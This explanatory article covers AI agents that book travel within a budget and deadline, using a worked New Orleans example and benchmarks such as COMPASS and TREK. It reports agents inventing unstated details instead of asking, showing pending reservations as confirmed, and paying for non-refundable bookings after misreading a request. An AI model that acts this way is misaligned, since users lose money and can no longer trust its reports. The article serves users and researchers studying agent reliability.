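# Handing an AI agent a task with a budget and a deadline: how reliable it is and how far to trust it

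## What a user hands over when an agent books something

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing its own steps and calling tools, such as a flight search, a booking form or a payment service. Travellers have asked language models for holiday ideas for several years, but giving one a budget, a date and permission to pay is newer. *What is Agentic AI, and would you trust it* (2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Oman Observer, described tools that could compare hotels and track fares but could not book on their own. A year later, several companies offer agents that can book.

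From the user's side the job looks simple. Here is an invented request of the kind these products invite:

> Two adults, Chicago to New Orleans, Friday 5 March to Monday 8 March 2027, three nights. At most $1,200 in total. Book it.

Nearly everything in this request is a hard constraint, meaning a condition the result must meet. A trip that costs $1,240 fails, however good it is, and so does a cheap one that returns on Sunday. A preference, such as for a nonstop flight or a hotel within walking distance of the music, makes one acceptable result better than another. This user has stated no preferences but surely has some. An agent can trade preferences against each other, but it can't give up a hard constraint without asking the user.

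By saying "book it," the user gives the agent authority to act, rather than a constraint or a preference. Without those words, the user would only be asking for advice.

### From request to receipt

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the request and a list of tools it may use, then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a flight search with the airports and dates filled in. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another call. Nobody scripts the order of the calls beforehand, but a booking has to go through much the same stages whichever product does it.

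The agent first reads the request and whatever it has on file about the user, perhaps a home address or a saved card. It turns these into a list of conditions: two passengers, out on 5 March, back on 8 March, a room for three nights, and a ceiling of $1,200 on everything. Some entries are guesses, because the user didn't specify which of Chicago's two large airports to use, what beds or bags the travelers need, or how early is too early to fly. The agent can ask about these details or fill them in without telling the user. A wrong entry at this stage is worse than most later mistakes because every search that follows will be based on it.

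In the search stage, the agent turns the conditions into queries and gets back offers for flights, with times, fares and baggage rules, and for rooms, with nightly rates and cancellation terms. An offer may not last, since another customer can take the last seat at the quoted fare while the agent is still looking at hotels.

In the comparison step, the agent turns the offers into a short list of whole trips. The flights and the room must share the same $1,200, so the agent can't just pick the best of each. Twenty flight pairings and thirty rooms make 600 possible trips. The agent has to discard every trip that breaks a hard constraint and rank the rest by the user's preferences, which in this case it has mostly inferred. The plan is drawn from the short list and consists of one itinerary, its total price, and the order in which to buy the parts.

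So far the agent has only searched and written text. To fill in the booking forms, it needs the plan and the user's personal details (names as they appear on the travellers' identity documents, dates of birth, an email address). This produces a checkout page that awaits confirmation. The agent should check the price on that page against the budget and go back to searching if it pushes the total past $1,200. To pay, the agent needs a card, or a token that stands in for one, and the user's permission. Payment produces a charge and a booking reference. If the flights and the hotel come from different sellers, the agent pays twice, and between the two payments the user has plane tickets but no hotel booking.

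In the last step, the agent reads the seller's responses and writes the user a message saying what it bought and for how much. The model generates this message, but the booking itself is recorded in the airline's and the hotel's systems, so the two can differ. 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026), a French article on a new booking assistant, mentions that agents in general sometimes show a reservation as confirmed while it is still pending.

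### Where advice stops

A chatbot can roughly match an agent in the early stages of a booking. In the Oman Observer article, Shilpa Ranganathan, chief product officer at the travel company Expedia Group, distinguished tools that summarise information and answer questions from tools that carry out tasks. In the article's hotel example, a chatbot recommends places that broadly fit the budget and offers links, while an agent finds the rates for the requested dates, checks that rooms are available and lists the results side by side. The agent's answer is more useful, but a user who dislikes either one can close the window and has lost only a few minutes.

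A user hands over more when an agent books a trip than when it only plans one. The agent spends money, acts under the user's name and takes steps that the user may not be able to reverse. PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* (2026) reports that language models can already recommend a hotel or assemble an itinerary, and that Booking Holdings, the parent company of Booking.com, is betting that the commercial value lies in the transaction that follows.

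A user who tells an agent to "book it" hands over both spending and judgment, and a budget limits only the spending. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a family that asks an agent to book a vacation within $5,000. The agent books flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly drops the checked bags. Every payment was within the authority the family gave, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," Wagman writes. The case is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. The New Orleans user has also capped spending, at $1,200, but set no comparable limit on the agent's judgment.

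Users can more easily overlook that the agent acts in their name. The tickets carry the travellers' names, and the agent may accept fare conditions that neither traveller has read. It also passes their personal details to sellers they may never have heard of. If the agent books a fare without checked bags against the customer's instructions, the airline knows only that the customer agreed to the fare, because it can't see what the customer told the agent.

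An agent may also take irreversible steps, which the user cannot undo or can undo only at a cost, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. 24matins relays a case, cited by a law firm, in which an AI concierge reserved a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller who was going to Naples, Italy. This is a second-hand anecdote about an unnamed product. A chatbot could have misread the request in the same way, but the traveller would have noticed the wrong suggestion or, at worst, asked again. The agent's mistake became expensive because it went on to pay, at a rate that allowed no refund. Irreversible steps therefore matter more to the user than their number suggests. The New Orleans job might involve dozens of searches and two purchases, and nearly all the possible loss would come from the purchases.

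### What agents could book in late 2026

Lola, an AI travel agent backed by Booking.com, launched on 29 September 2026. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) lists trips, concert tickets and restaurants among the things it can book. *Lola, i co-founder di Kayak lanciano un assistente AI* (Motta, 2026) credits the launch to co-founders of the travel search site Kayak. 24matins reports that the user chats in ordinary language, Lola asks follow-up questions, and the user can search, compare and book in the same conversation with live prices and availability. Lola's offers come from the Booking.com group's own brands, including Agoda, Priceline and OpenTable, and from outside partners. Basic access is free, and paid plans cost about $5 or $25 a month with a twelve-month commitment and include discounts of up to 15% on four- and five-star hotels.

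In October 2026 Booking Holdings' second entrant, Vayo, announced its launch in private beta, with a planned investment of $100 million from the parent company (Vayo, 2026). Bishop (2026), in *Booking Holdings unveils AI travel startup Vayo, based in Seattle*, describes it as a bet that agents built for travel will plan and manage trips better than general-purpose assistants. Vayo started with planning and added booking about a month later. According to 商傳媒's *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, it places orders either through a direct connection to the supplier's system or by operating the supplier's website as a person would. If a supplier refuses third-party booking, Vayo sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to pay. Seyfferth (2026), in *KI-Agent Vayo bucht Reisen auch beim Booking-Rivalen Expedia*, notes that Vayo also books trips on Expedia,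 a direct competitor of its parent.

A browser agent operates websites by reading pages and clicking buttons. In principle it can buy anywhere a person can, with no prior arrangement with the seller, but in practice the seller has to tolerate it. Some sellers, including Amazon and United Airlines, have moved to keep agents out.

General assistants have also begun to offer booking. Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September 2026, can book travel and make payments on a person's behalf, according to Revell (2026) in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer on which the agent works, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. OpenAI followed three weeks later with dots, which its announcement, *Introducing dots*, describes as always-on agents. The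 Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Google has been more tentative, running a limited test of hotel booking with users in the United States, as Corry (2026) reported in *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units*.

Dots AI agents gained a way to pay on 13 November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. In the process that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID. The card network then issues a token with its own number,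 security code and expiry date, and the seller charges that token. The wallet is currently open only to US subscribers on the Pro plan. In a company statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), OpenAI says it expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set in advance.

If a wallet requires the user to approve every purchase, the New Orleans trip might take only two approvals on a phone, one for the airline and one for the hotel. The agent has still chosen the flights and the hotel, out of 600 combinations that the user never saw. Wagman objects that an agent which needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button, but that understates how much of the choice the user has already handed over.

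The same applies outside travel. An office manager who asks an agent to buy ten monitors by Monday for under $2,500 is handing over the same kind of job, with a delivery date instead of a weekend. So is someone who asks an agent to arrange a dinner for thirty, where the irreversible step is paying the caterer's deposit. A grocery order is smaller and mistakes in it usually matter less, but it still has a budget and a delivery slot. It may also involve a nut allergy, which is a hard constraint even if the user didn't mention it.

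### Ability, reliability and trust

Coverage of an agent's launch shows what it can attempt. People tend to move from that to whether they should let it, which involves three separate questions.

One successful run is enough to show that an agent is able to book the New Orleans trip. A run succeeds if the agent books two seats and a room, on the right dates, for $1,200 or less.

Whether it will do so next time depends on its reliability, which covers how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs and how bad its failures are. An agent is consistent if it gets similar results from the same request on ten different days. It is robust if small disturbances don't affect the result, such as a user who writes "twelve hundred bucks, tops" or a hotel website that loads slowly. It is predictable if someone can tell beforehand which jobs will go wrong. Failures also vary in severity, and a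 total that runs $15 over is less serious than a non-refundable flight in the wrong week. An average success rate hides most of these differences. For example, two agents might each succeed nine times in ten, but one fails only on trips with a late arrival and stops to ask when it meets one, while the other fails without pattern and pays anyway. Most people would rather give their card to the first.

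A user's trust in an agent can be higher or lower than its reliability warrants, and the survey figures in the Oman Observer article suggest that the two are only loosely connected. The travel publication Skift found in 2025 that only 2% of travellers were ready to let AI book or modify plans autonomously after human guidance. A Booking.com report from the same year found that 12% were comfortable with AI making independent decisions. Yet more than 90% of travellers in Skift's research said they highly trusted AI-generated travel information. These surveys predate most of the products above, so respondents were mostly judging something they had not tried. Their answers are also hard to reconcile, because a traveller who believes the agent's account of the options and insists only on confirming the booking has still delegated most of the decision.

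The user needs calibrated trust, which means trusting the agent when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. This is harder than knowing how reliable the agent is overall. Suppose an agent prepares ten trips and gets eight right. A user who approves all ten pays for two bad trips, and one who refuses all ten loses eight good ones. A user who knows the agent is right 80% of the time might approve each trip with a probability of 80%, without looking at it. On average, that user would still approve 1.6 of the two bad trips and reject 1.6 of the eight good ones, so matching overall trust to the agent's record hardly helps. To approve the eight good trips and stop the two bad ones, the user needs some sign that a particular trip is wrong before the agent pays for it.

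## Stating the goal, the budget and the dates so that they can be checked

The simplest way to tell that a trip is wrong is to check it against the user's conditions, but some conditions are too loose to fail. An agent could defend almost any booking as "a nice hotel near the music," whereas a person or a program can easily test for "a review score of at least 8.0, within a mile of Frenchmen Street." *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI travel agents, writes every hard constraint as a database filter that a trip either passes or fails. Users don't need to write filters, but they can ask whether a stranger with the itinerary and the receipts could tell if the trip meets each condition.

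### What "under $1,200" covers

Suppose the agent finds return flights from Chicago to New Orleans at $260 a person and a room at $170 a night. Two fares cost $520 and three nights cost $510, so the advertised total is $1,030. The hotel then adds $25 a night in taxes and fees, or $75, and the airline charges each traveller $35 for a checked bag, or $70. The all-in price, meaning everything the user will pay, is $1,175. That leaves $25 of the $1,200 budget, compared with $170 at the advertised total. If the bag charge applied in each direction, the all-in price would be $1,245, which is over budget.

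Someone who types "under $1,200" probably means the all-in price for both travellers. An agent could also take it as a limit per person, or as a limit on the advertised price before taxes and fees. With the $170 room this makes no difference, but with a room at $220 it does:

| Reading of "under $1,200" | Room at $170 | Room at $220 |
|---|---|---|
| Per person, all-in | $587.50, passes | $662.50, passes |
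| For both, as advertised | $1,030, passes | $1,180, passes |
| For both, all-in | $1,175, passes | $1,325, fails |

The original request set the budget at "$1,200 in total," which rules out the per-person reading but leaves unclear whether the total includes fees. Even a careful test can miss fees. Qin and colleagues check a hotel budget by multiplying the number of rooms by the nightly price and the number of nights. By that formula the room in the example costs $510, but the user pays $585, so an agent could pass the test and still overspend.

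### What "that weekend" leaves open

If a couple ask for a trip to New Orleans "that weekend", the agent has to work out which weekend they mean and whether it starts on Friday afternoon or Saturday morning. The original request names its dates, but the agent could still book a flight that lands just before midnight on Friday 5 March and a flight home at 6 a.m. on Monday. The couple would then pay for three nights but have only two full days there. Stating a latest arrival time and an earliest departure time for the flight home prevents this.

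Times need a time zone too. Airlines print local times, and Chicago and New Orleans are both on Central Time, so "by 6 p.m." is clear on this route, though a traveller from New York might mean 6 p.m. Eastern. The booking deadline is easier to get wrong, because an agent on a cloud computer may use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and midnight UTC is 6 p.m. in Chicago in winter. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example from office work, in which an agent building a daily sales report stops to ask which time zone defines a business day.

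### What the agent may trade away

A wish is a hard constraint if the user would refuse a trip that lacked it, and a preference otherwise. Unstated needs are harder to sort because they aren't on the user's list. A wheelchair user needs a lift or a ground-floor room, but may not think to tell an agent that has booked for them before. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test for shopping agents, spreads the shopper's requirements over the request, a saved profile and the answers to follow-up questions. A booking agent could look in the same places, though a saved profile won't include recent changes, such as an ankle broken last week.

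An agent may find a need in a traveller's profile and still give it too little weight. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for travel planning over several rounds of conversation, counts walking tolerance among the soft preferences it derives from a profile, but for someone who can't walk far it is a hard constraint. *TREK* (2026) notes that TravelPlanner, an earlier benchmark, leaves out unstated preferences.

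Sometimes the conditions conflict. In Trip+, the agent can answer each message with a plan, a question or a report that no solution exists, and a booking agent needs the same options. If no trip meets every hard constraint, it should stop and tell the user which one fails. With a room at $180 instead of $170, the all-in price of the New Orleans trip is $1,205, which is $5 over budget. The user should decide whether to accept that, even if most people would. If a likely need conflicts with a stated limit, the agent should ask. Suppose one of the travellers uses a wheelchair and the only hotel with a lift costs $200 a night. The total is then $1,265, and the agent should check with the user before dropping either the lift or the budget.

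When only preferences conflict, the agent needs a way to choose which to give up, and a plain wish list doesn't provide one. In some COMPASS tasks, the user lists desirable features and the score is the share that the trip includes. One business traveller going to Grand Teton National Park has eight wishes, including a gym, a spa and an airport shuttle, and the best available hotel satisfies six. The score doesn't show whether the missing two were the ones that mattered. Ranking the wishes solves that, but an agent that follows a ranking strictly would spend whatever is left in the budget on a small gain in the top item. It helps to attach a price limit to a wish, such as "nonstop, if it adds no more than $10 per person."

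If the user states no preferences, the choice depends on the model's own preferences, which vary between models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models the same choices among 179 real New York hotels. GPT-5.4's bookings averaged $247 a night, while those of Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393. Preferences also differed within a model family. At a nightly rate of about $250, GPT-5.4's choices implied that it would pay $107 more for one extra point of review score, while the smallest model in its family would pay $500 more. Users rarely know which model a product runs on, and are even less likely to know its preferences.

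### The request before and after

The wish, as someone might type it:

> Book us New Orleans that weekend, under $1,200.

The same wish with conditions that someone can check:

> Book a trip from Chicago (O'Hare or Midway) to New Orleans for two adults sharing one room.
>
> It must:
> - leave on Friday 5 March 2027 and land by 6 p.m. New Orleans time
> - start home on Monday 8 March, no earlier than noon
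> - include three hotel nights, from 5 to 8 March
> - cost at most $1,200 for both of us together, counting fares, room, taxes, fees and one checked bag each, but not meals or local transport
>
> Preferences, most important first: nonstop flights, if they add no more than $10 per person; a hotel within a mile of the French Quarter; the lowest price.
>
> If nothing meets every condition, book nothing and tell me which one fails. Before paying, ask me about any missing detail that could make us refuse the trip. Decide the rest yourself and list what you assumed. Finish by 6 p.m. Chicago time on Friday 15 January 2027.

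This takes a few minutes to write. The $1,175 trip passes if its flight times fit, but the $220 room fails because it costs too much, and the midnight arrival fails because it is too late.

### When the conditions come out one at a time

Few users write all this down at the start, and Qin and colleagues designed COMPASS to reflect this. Its 281 tasks involve planning trips to 20 US national parks, with more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers from Booking.com. A language model plays the user. At each turn, a program updates that model's instructions with what it has already revealed and whether to bring up another constraint. One simulated user wants six nights near Death Valley in August for at most $1,400, as cheaply as possible. This user adds only later that the hotel must be within 40 km of the park and have air conditioning, an obvious need there in August.

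For each task, an exhaustive search finds every package that passes all the filters and ranks them by the user's aim. An agent's final proposal is feasible if it is on this list, and optimal if it ranks near the top, for example in the best 5% or 10%. The Death Valley task has 51 feasible packages, the cheapest at $1,062.60. A $1,390 package could be feasible, but it would be a poor answer for someone who asked for the cheapest. The leading models proposed feasible trips in 70–90% of tasks but optimal ones in only 20–60%, even though the users had said explicitly what they wanted to minimise or maximise.

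The main cause was too little searching. The models rarely made mistakes in calling the search tools, but they often stopped after seeing a small part of the available options. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs for systematic searching raised its share of top-10% trips from 57% to 66%. Asking the agent to double-check its answer made no significant difference for any model tested.

In COMPASS, models performed worse when users took more turns to reveal their constraints, which favours stating everything at once. They also performed worse as the number of constraints grew, and most dropped sharply beyond seven, although GPT-5 and Claude coped with eight or more. Longer lists probably take longer to reveal, so the two effects may overlap. Qin and colleagues count location, dates, room occupancy, budget and number of travellers as five constraints. The rewritten request also has arrival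 and departure times, making seven, so there isn't much room to add wishes to the "must" list just to be safe.

Human reviewers found invented facts in 6.1% of the simulated users' replies, and these may have caused some of the agents' failures.

### Whether agents ask or guess

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and context together don't identify one intended course of action. By that standard, even the rewritten request is underspecified, since many trips could satisfy it. The missing details matter when the user would care what the agent chooses.

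Agents often fill such gaps without saying so. In the earlier tests that *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews, ten models consistently asked too few questions, and the problem grew as conversations went on. Agents also tended to invent missing details for tool calls instead of asking for them. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still rarely ask about it. They ask even less once they have retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous. That is a bad sign for booking agents, which spend most of their time retrieving offers.

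Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave both versions to three research agents. Most often the agents didn't notice the gap, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers where the agent hadn't noticed the gap, possibly because agents notice the larger gaps. Leaving out the scope, such as the period or the place, did more harm than leaving out preferences. The agents' citations stayed about as accurate, so a reader would have seen a well-supported answer to a slightly different question. The study covered only written reports, but booking a well-reviewed hotel for the wrong weekend would be a similar failure.

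Tests on travel requests show similar weaknesses. In Trip+, 18 models had to choose between planning, asking and reporting that there was no solution, and they chose correctly in 34% to 90% of turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, chose correctly 77% of the time when the request was ambiguous. It did better once the user had cleared up the ambiguity, but still scored only 0.72 for carrying out the updated request. In longer conversations where conditions accumulated, that score fell to 0.41 at the ambiguous turn.

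TravelBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses real requests to Amap, Alibaba's map service. It has 500 requests that an agent can handle alone, 500 that call for follow-up questions and 100 that it can't fulfil. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 83 out of 100 on the requests that needed questions but recognised only 51% of the impossible ones. One version of Kimi K2 scored only 50 on the requests that needed questions but recognised 94% of the impossible ones. Testing an agent with a vague request therefore tells a user little about how it will handle an impossible one.

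TravelBench probably understates the problem of agents guessing instead of asking. Cheng and colleagues put a request in the follow-up group only if GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had asked a question in all six trial runs. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of a sample of these labels, but the method excludes any request on which both models confidently guessed, and users have most reason to worry about those requests.

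Missing information is also more useful to an agent early in the task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from office and software tasks and supplied it at a chosen point in the work. In one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, agents that received the missing information after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, against 40% for agents that never received it. Supplying it after 70% of the work no longer helped. Details about input data stayed useful until about halfway. When the agents could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, and the first question came on average 43–50% of the way through. By then a booking agent might have bought the flights. These models have since been replaced, so the rates may have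 changed, but a question about the dates is still more useful before the first purchase.

### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding when to ask. The agent estimates how good its best choice would be if it acted now, and how good its choice would be on average after hearing the user's answer. The difference is the value of the question:

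value of question = expected result after the answer − expected result now

The agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of bothering the user.

Suppose the New Orleans couple hadn't set an arrival time, and a flight that lands at 11 p.m. would save them $90. The agent estimates a 20% chance that they have plans for Friday evening, and that missing them would be as bad as losing $300. Booking the late flight without asking is worth $90 − 0.2 × $300 = $30 more on average than booking the early one. If the agent asks first, it will book the late flight 80% of the time, saving the couple $90, and the early one otherwise, for an average gain of $72. The question is therefore worth $42, far more than the half minute it takes to answer. But if a missed evening would cost the couple only $60, the late flight is the better choice whatever they answer, and the question is worth nothing. *Rational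 Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that a question can be informative without being relevant to the task.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on choosing flights, shopping from vague requests and guessing games. When agents asked a fixed number of questions, raising that number increased the benefit at first, then reduced it as the burden on the user grew. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it depends on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. Nobody knows how accurate an agent's 20% estimate for Friday evening plans would be.

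Asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce better results, even if we ignore the effort of answering them. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. Wang and colleagues model an agent that can search the user's records, ask the user, or do other work. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the couple's old emails show whether they check bags, and that a search finds this information 80% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, a second has only a 13% chance. A sensible agent would probably search once, then ask, and compare hotels while it waits for a reply.

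Users can influence how much an agent asks. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks when instructed not to guess, and 56% when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, though each question then improved its results more. A general instruction to ask may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The rewritten New Orleans request therefore specifies which questions are worth asking, although no study has tested that wording.

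Answering an assistant's questions can also make people check its work less, which the rule does not take into account. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York, with an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person received three answers, two of which broke one of the stated constraints. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the plan that a question had covered.

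In the New Orleans case, the agent might ask whether the couple would rather fly nonstop or save money, get the answer "nonstop," and offer a nonstop flight that lands at 8 p.m. Because the offer matches the preference they gave, they could easily miss that it breaks the 6 p.m. limit. Having the limit in writing might not prevent this. The people in the experiment had every constraint in a written brief and could have caught each error by checking the answer against the brief.

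## How often agents produce a plan that meets every constraint

The rewritten New Orleans request has seven hard constraints, and a trip has to meet all of them. Suppose an agent satisfies each constraint on 95% of trips, and that missing one makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. The share of trips on which it satisfies all seven is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

so three trips in ten break something. At 90% per constraint, only 48% of trips pass. For 95% of whole trips to pass, the agent would have to satisfy each constraint 99.3% of the time.

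In practice, failures overlap. An agent that books the wrong weekend gets the departure date, the return date and the hotel nights wrong on one trip, so the same number of failures affects fewer trips. The share of trips that pass could be anywhere from 65%, if no trip had more than one failure, to 95%, if all the failures fell on the same trips. A user therefore learns fairly little from an agent's score on each separate constraint, and the useful tests are the ones that count how many trips meet every constraint.

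### TREK's 800 trips

*TREK*, from mid-2026, tests agents on 800 travel requests, of which 533 have a solution and 267 don't. Each request has eight to twelve conditions, including the number of travellers, the length of the trip, the budget and usually a description of who is travelling. The agent, which can't ask the user questions, searches a database of 212,530 invented flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars, then submits either a day-by-day plan or a refusal.

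A program scores each answer by fixed rules, with no language model as judge. It checks that the plan includes everything the user asked for, covers every city, stays within the budget and suits the travellers. It also checks that every booking exists in the database, that attractions are open at the planned times and that the travellers have time to get from one place to the next. A single invented hotel makes the whole plan fail. For every solvable request, the designers supplied a reference plan that gets full marks. Fifteen researchers and travel professionals rated the realism of these plans at 4.25 out of 5 on average.

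GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, met every condition on 46.2% of the solvable requests. The median model managed 6.6%.

| Model | Met every condition | Refused impossible trips correctly | Broke the budget | Left too little travel time | Missed an unstated need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 97.0% | 5.3% | 13.3% | 53.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.1% | 93.6% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5 | 13.1% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 55.7% | 72.2% |
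| Kimi K2 Thinking (median) | 6.6% | 87.3% | 16.3% | 68.5% | 74.9% |
| Nova Pro (lowest) | 0.0% | 59.9% | 27.0% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

Multiplying GPT-5.6's pass rates on the separate checks gives about 33%, the share of plans that would pass every check if failures were independent. The actual share is higher because failures tend to occur in the same plans, but it is still low. More computing didn't produce better plans. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per request, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used 270,000 and met every condition on 4.9% of requests.

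In a third of the impossible requests, the user names a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist. In another third, no direct flight serves a required leg, and in the rest, the budget is below the cheapest possible trip. The agent gets credit only if it refuses and gives the right reason, which GPT-5.6 did 97.0% of the time. That is encouraging for the New Orleans couple, whose request asks for the same thing, but the agents' instructions listed the three possible reasons, which must have helped. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly refused 91.0% of the impossible requests here, but caught only about half of those in TravelBench, which are impossible for other reasons. GPT-5.6's error rate over all 800 requests implies that it also failed to treat about 27 of the 533 solvable ones as solvable.

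### Which conditions the plans break

Missing an unstated need was one of the two most common failures for all 15 models, and by far the most common for GPT-5.6. The unstated needs in TREK are fairly easy to spot. A request might say "for elderly travelers," and the agent has to work out that they need a lift or grab bars and search for them. The instructions also warned the agents that the description of the travellers was a requirement. Nobody has yet tested a harder version, in which the user writes only that a grandmother struggles with stairs.

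It is less clear how many real travellers would reject these plans. For each type of traveller, the designers listed suitable facilities, and a hotel passes if it has any one of them. A hotel with Braille signs but no lift therefore passes for a "disabled traveler," even though it is no use to someone in a wheelchair. But the only facility listed for a business traveller's hire car is onboard Wi-Fi, and few people would cancel a trip because the car lacked it. If we leave out unstated needs and multiply GPT-5.6's other pass rates, we get about 61%. This rough estimate suggests that many of the model's plans would fail even for travellers with no special needs.

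The next most common failure was timing. GPT-5.6 left too little travel time in 13.3% of cases, and every other model did so in more than half. The agents had a free tool that returned the exact minimum time the scoring program required. Qwen3-Next called it on 95.6% of requests and still failed the timing check on 93.8%, so looking up the minimum time was evidently not the main difficulty.

GPT-5.6 handled money much better. TREK gives each plan a budget score that shrinks as the overspend grows:

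budget score = exp(−4 × overspend ÷ budget)

A plan within budget scores 1. A plan 25% over scores exp(−1), or 0.37, and one 50% over scores 0.14. With a $1,200 limit, a $1,205 trip would score 0.98, the $1,325 trip with the more expensive room 0.66, and a $1,500 trip 0.37. The headline result counts a trip only if it scores 1 on every check, so the $1,205 trip fails just as the $1,500 trip does. The designers also tried accepting 0.95 on every check, which would pass a New Orleans trip costing up to $1,215. This changed no model's total by more than one request, so near misses don't explain the low scores.

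About half of TREK's solvable requests have a tight budget, 2–10% above the price of the cheapest valid plan, and the rest have a budget 35–80% above it. If the cheapest trip that suits the New Orleans couple is $1,175, their $1,200 limit is 2.1% above that, which would make it one of the tightest budgets in the test.

### Budgets in other tests

Other researchers have found far worse budgeting, mostly with older models. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,150 requests to DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-8B. Each model kept to the budget in fewer than 40% of its plans. GPT-4o did so in 38.26% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, in 31.10%. A conventional planning program that treated the budget as a strict limit kept to it in 92.17%.

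These models worked without tools, so they had to do the arithmetic themselves. The researchers then tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, and it kept to the budget in 57.03% of plans. On the hardest requests, which have more preferences and sometimes a deliberately low budget, the figure was only 28%. Claude Code ran on a slightly newer Claude model than the one in the main test, which may explain some of the improvement.

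A long task can make budgeting harder. Bui, Li and Liu (2026), in *HiMAP-Travel*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to plan trips of several days. When it planned a five-day trip one day after another, it was within budget 98% of the time on day one, 76% on day three and 42% on day five. They attribute this to search results piling up in the model's input until the budget, stated at the start, has less influence on what it writes. That may be right, but costs also add up, so any planner that spends a little too much each day will go over budget towards the end. When they gave each day to a separate copy of the model and used ordinary software to track total spending across the copies, the day-five figure rose to 91%.

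The budget probably accounts for about a third of failures, though the share is uncertain even within this one study. Bui and colleagues give 45% in their description of the test, 34.0% for 200 failed plans that they examined by hand, and 31.6% for 637 failures that a program sorted. The total of 637 is odd, because their pass rate on 1,000 test requests leaves only about 473 failures.

### Why long lists of constraints are harder

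*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 requests for trips in five European cities, where museum entry times, restaurant reservations and travel times depend on one another. For example, a 10:30 museum entry pushes lunch past noon and leaves less time for the afternoon. GPT-5.2 produced a workable schedule for 32.67% of the requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 21.33%. Eight other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse. People solved 77.86% of a sample of 30.

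GPT-5.2 broke about 22% of the hard constraints on average, but a schedule works only if it meets all of them. Across all the models, 36.3% of schedules worked when a request had six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. If the constraints failed independently, the 36.3% rate would imply about 20% at ten or eleven. The actual drop is much steeper, presumably because each additional constraint also restricts the ways of meeting the others. COMPASS also showed a sharp decline once tasks had more than seven constraints.

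Missing information wasn't the main reason plans failed. On the 30 requests with the most fixed appointments, the researchers gave the models an orderly list of every opening time, entry slot and travel time. GPT-5.2 solved 36.67% of these requests both with and without the list.

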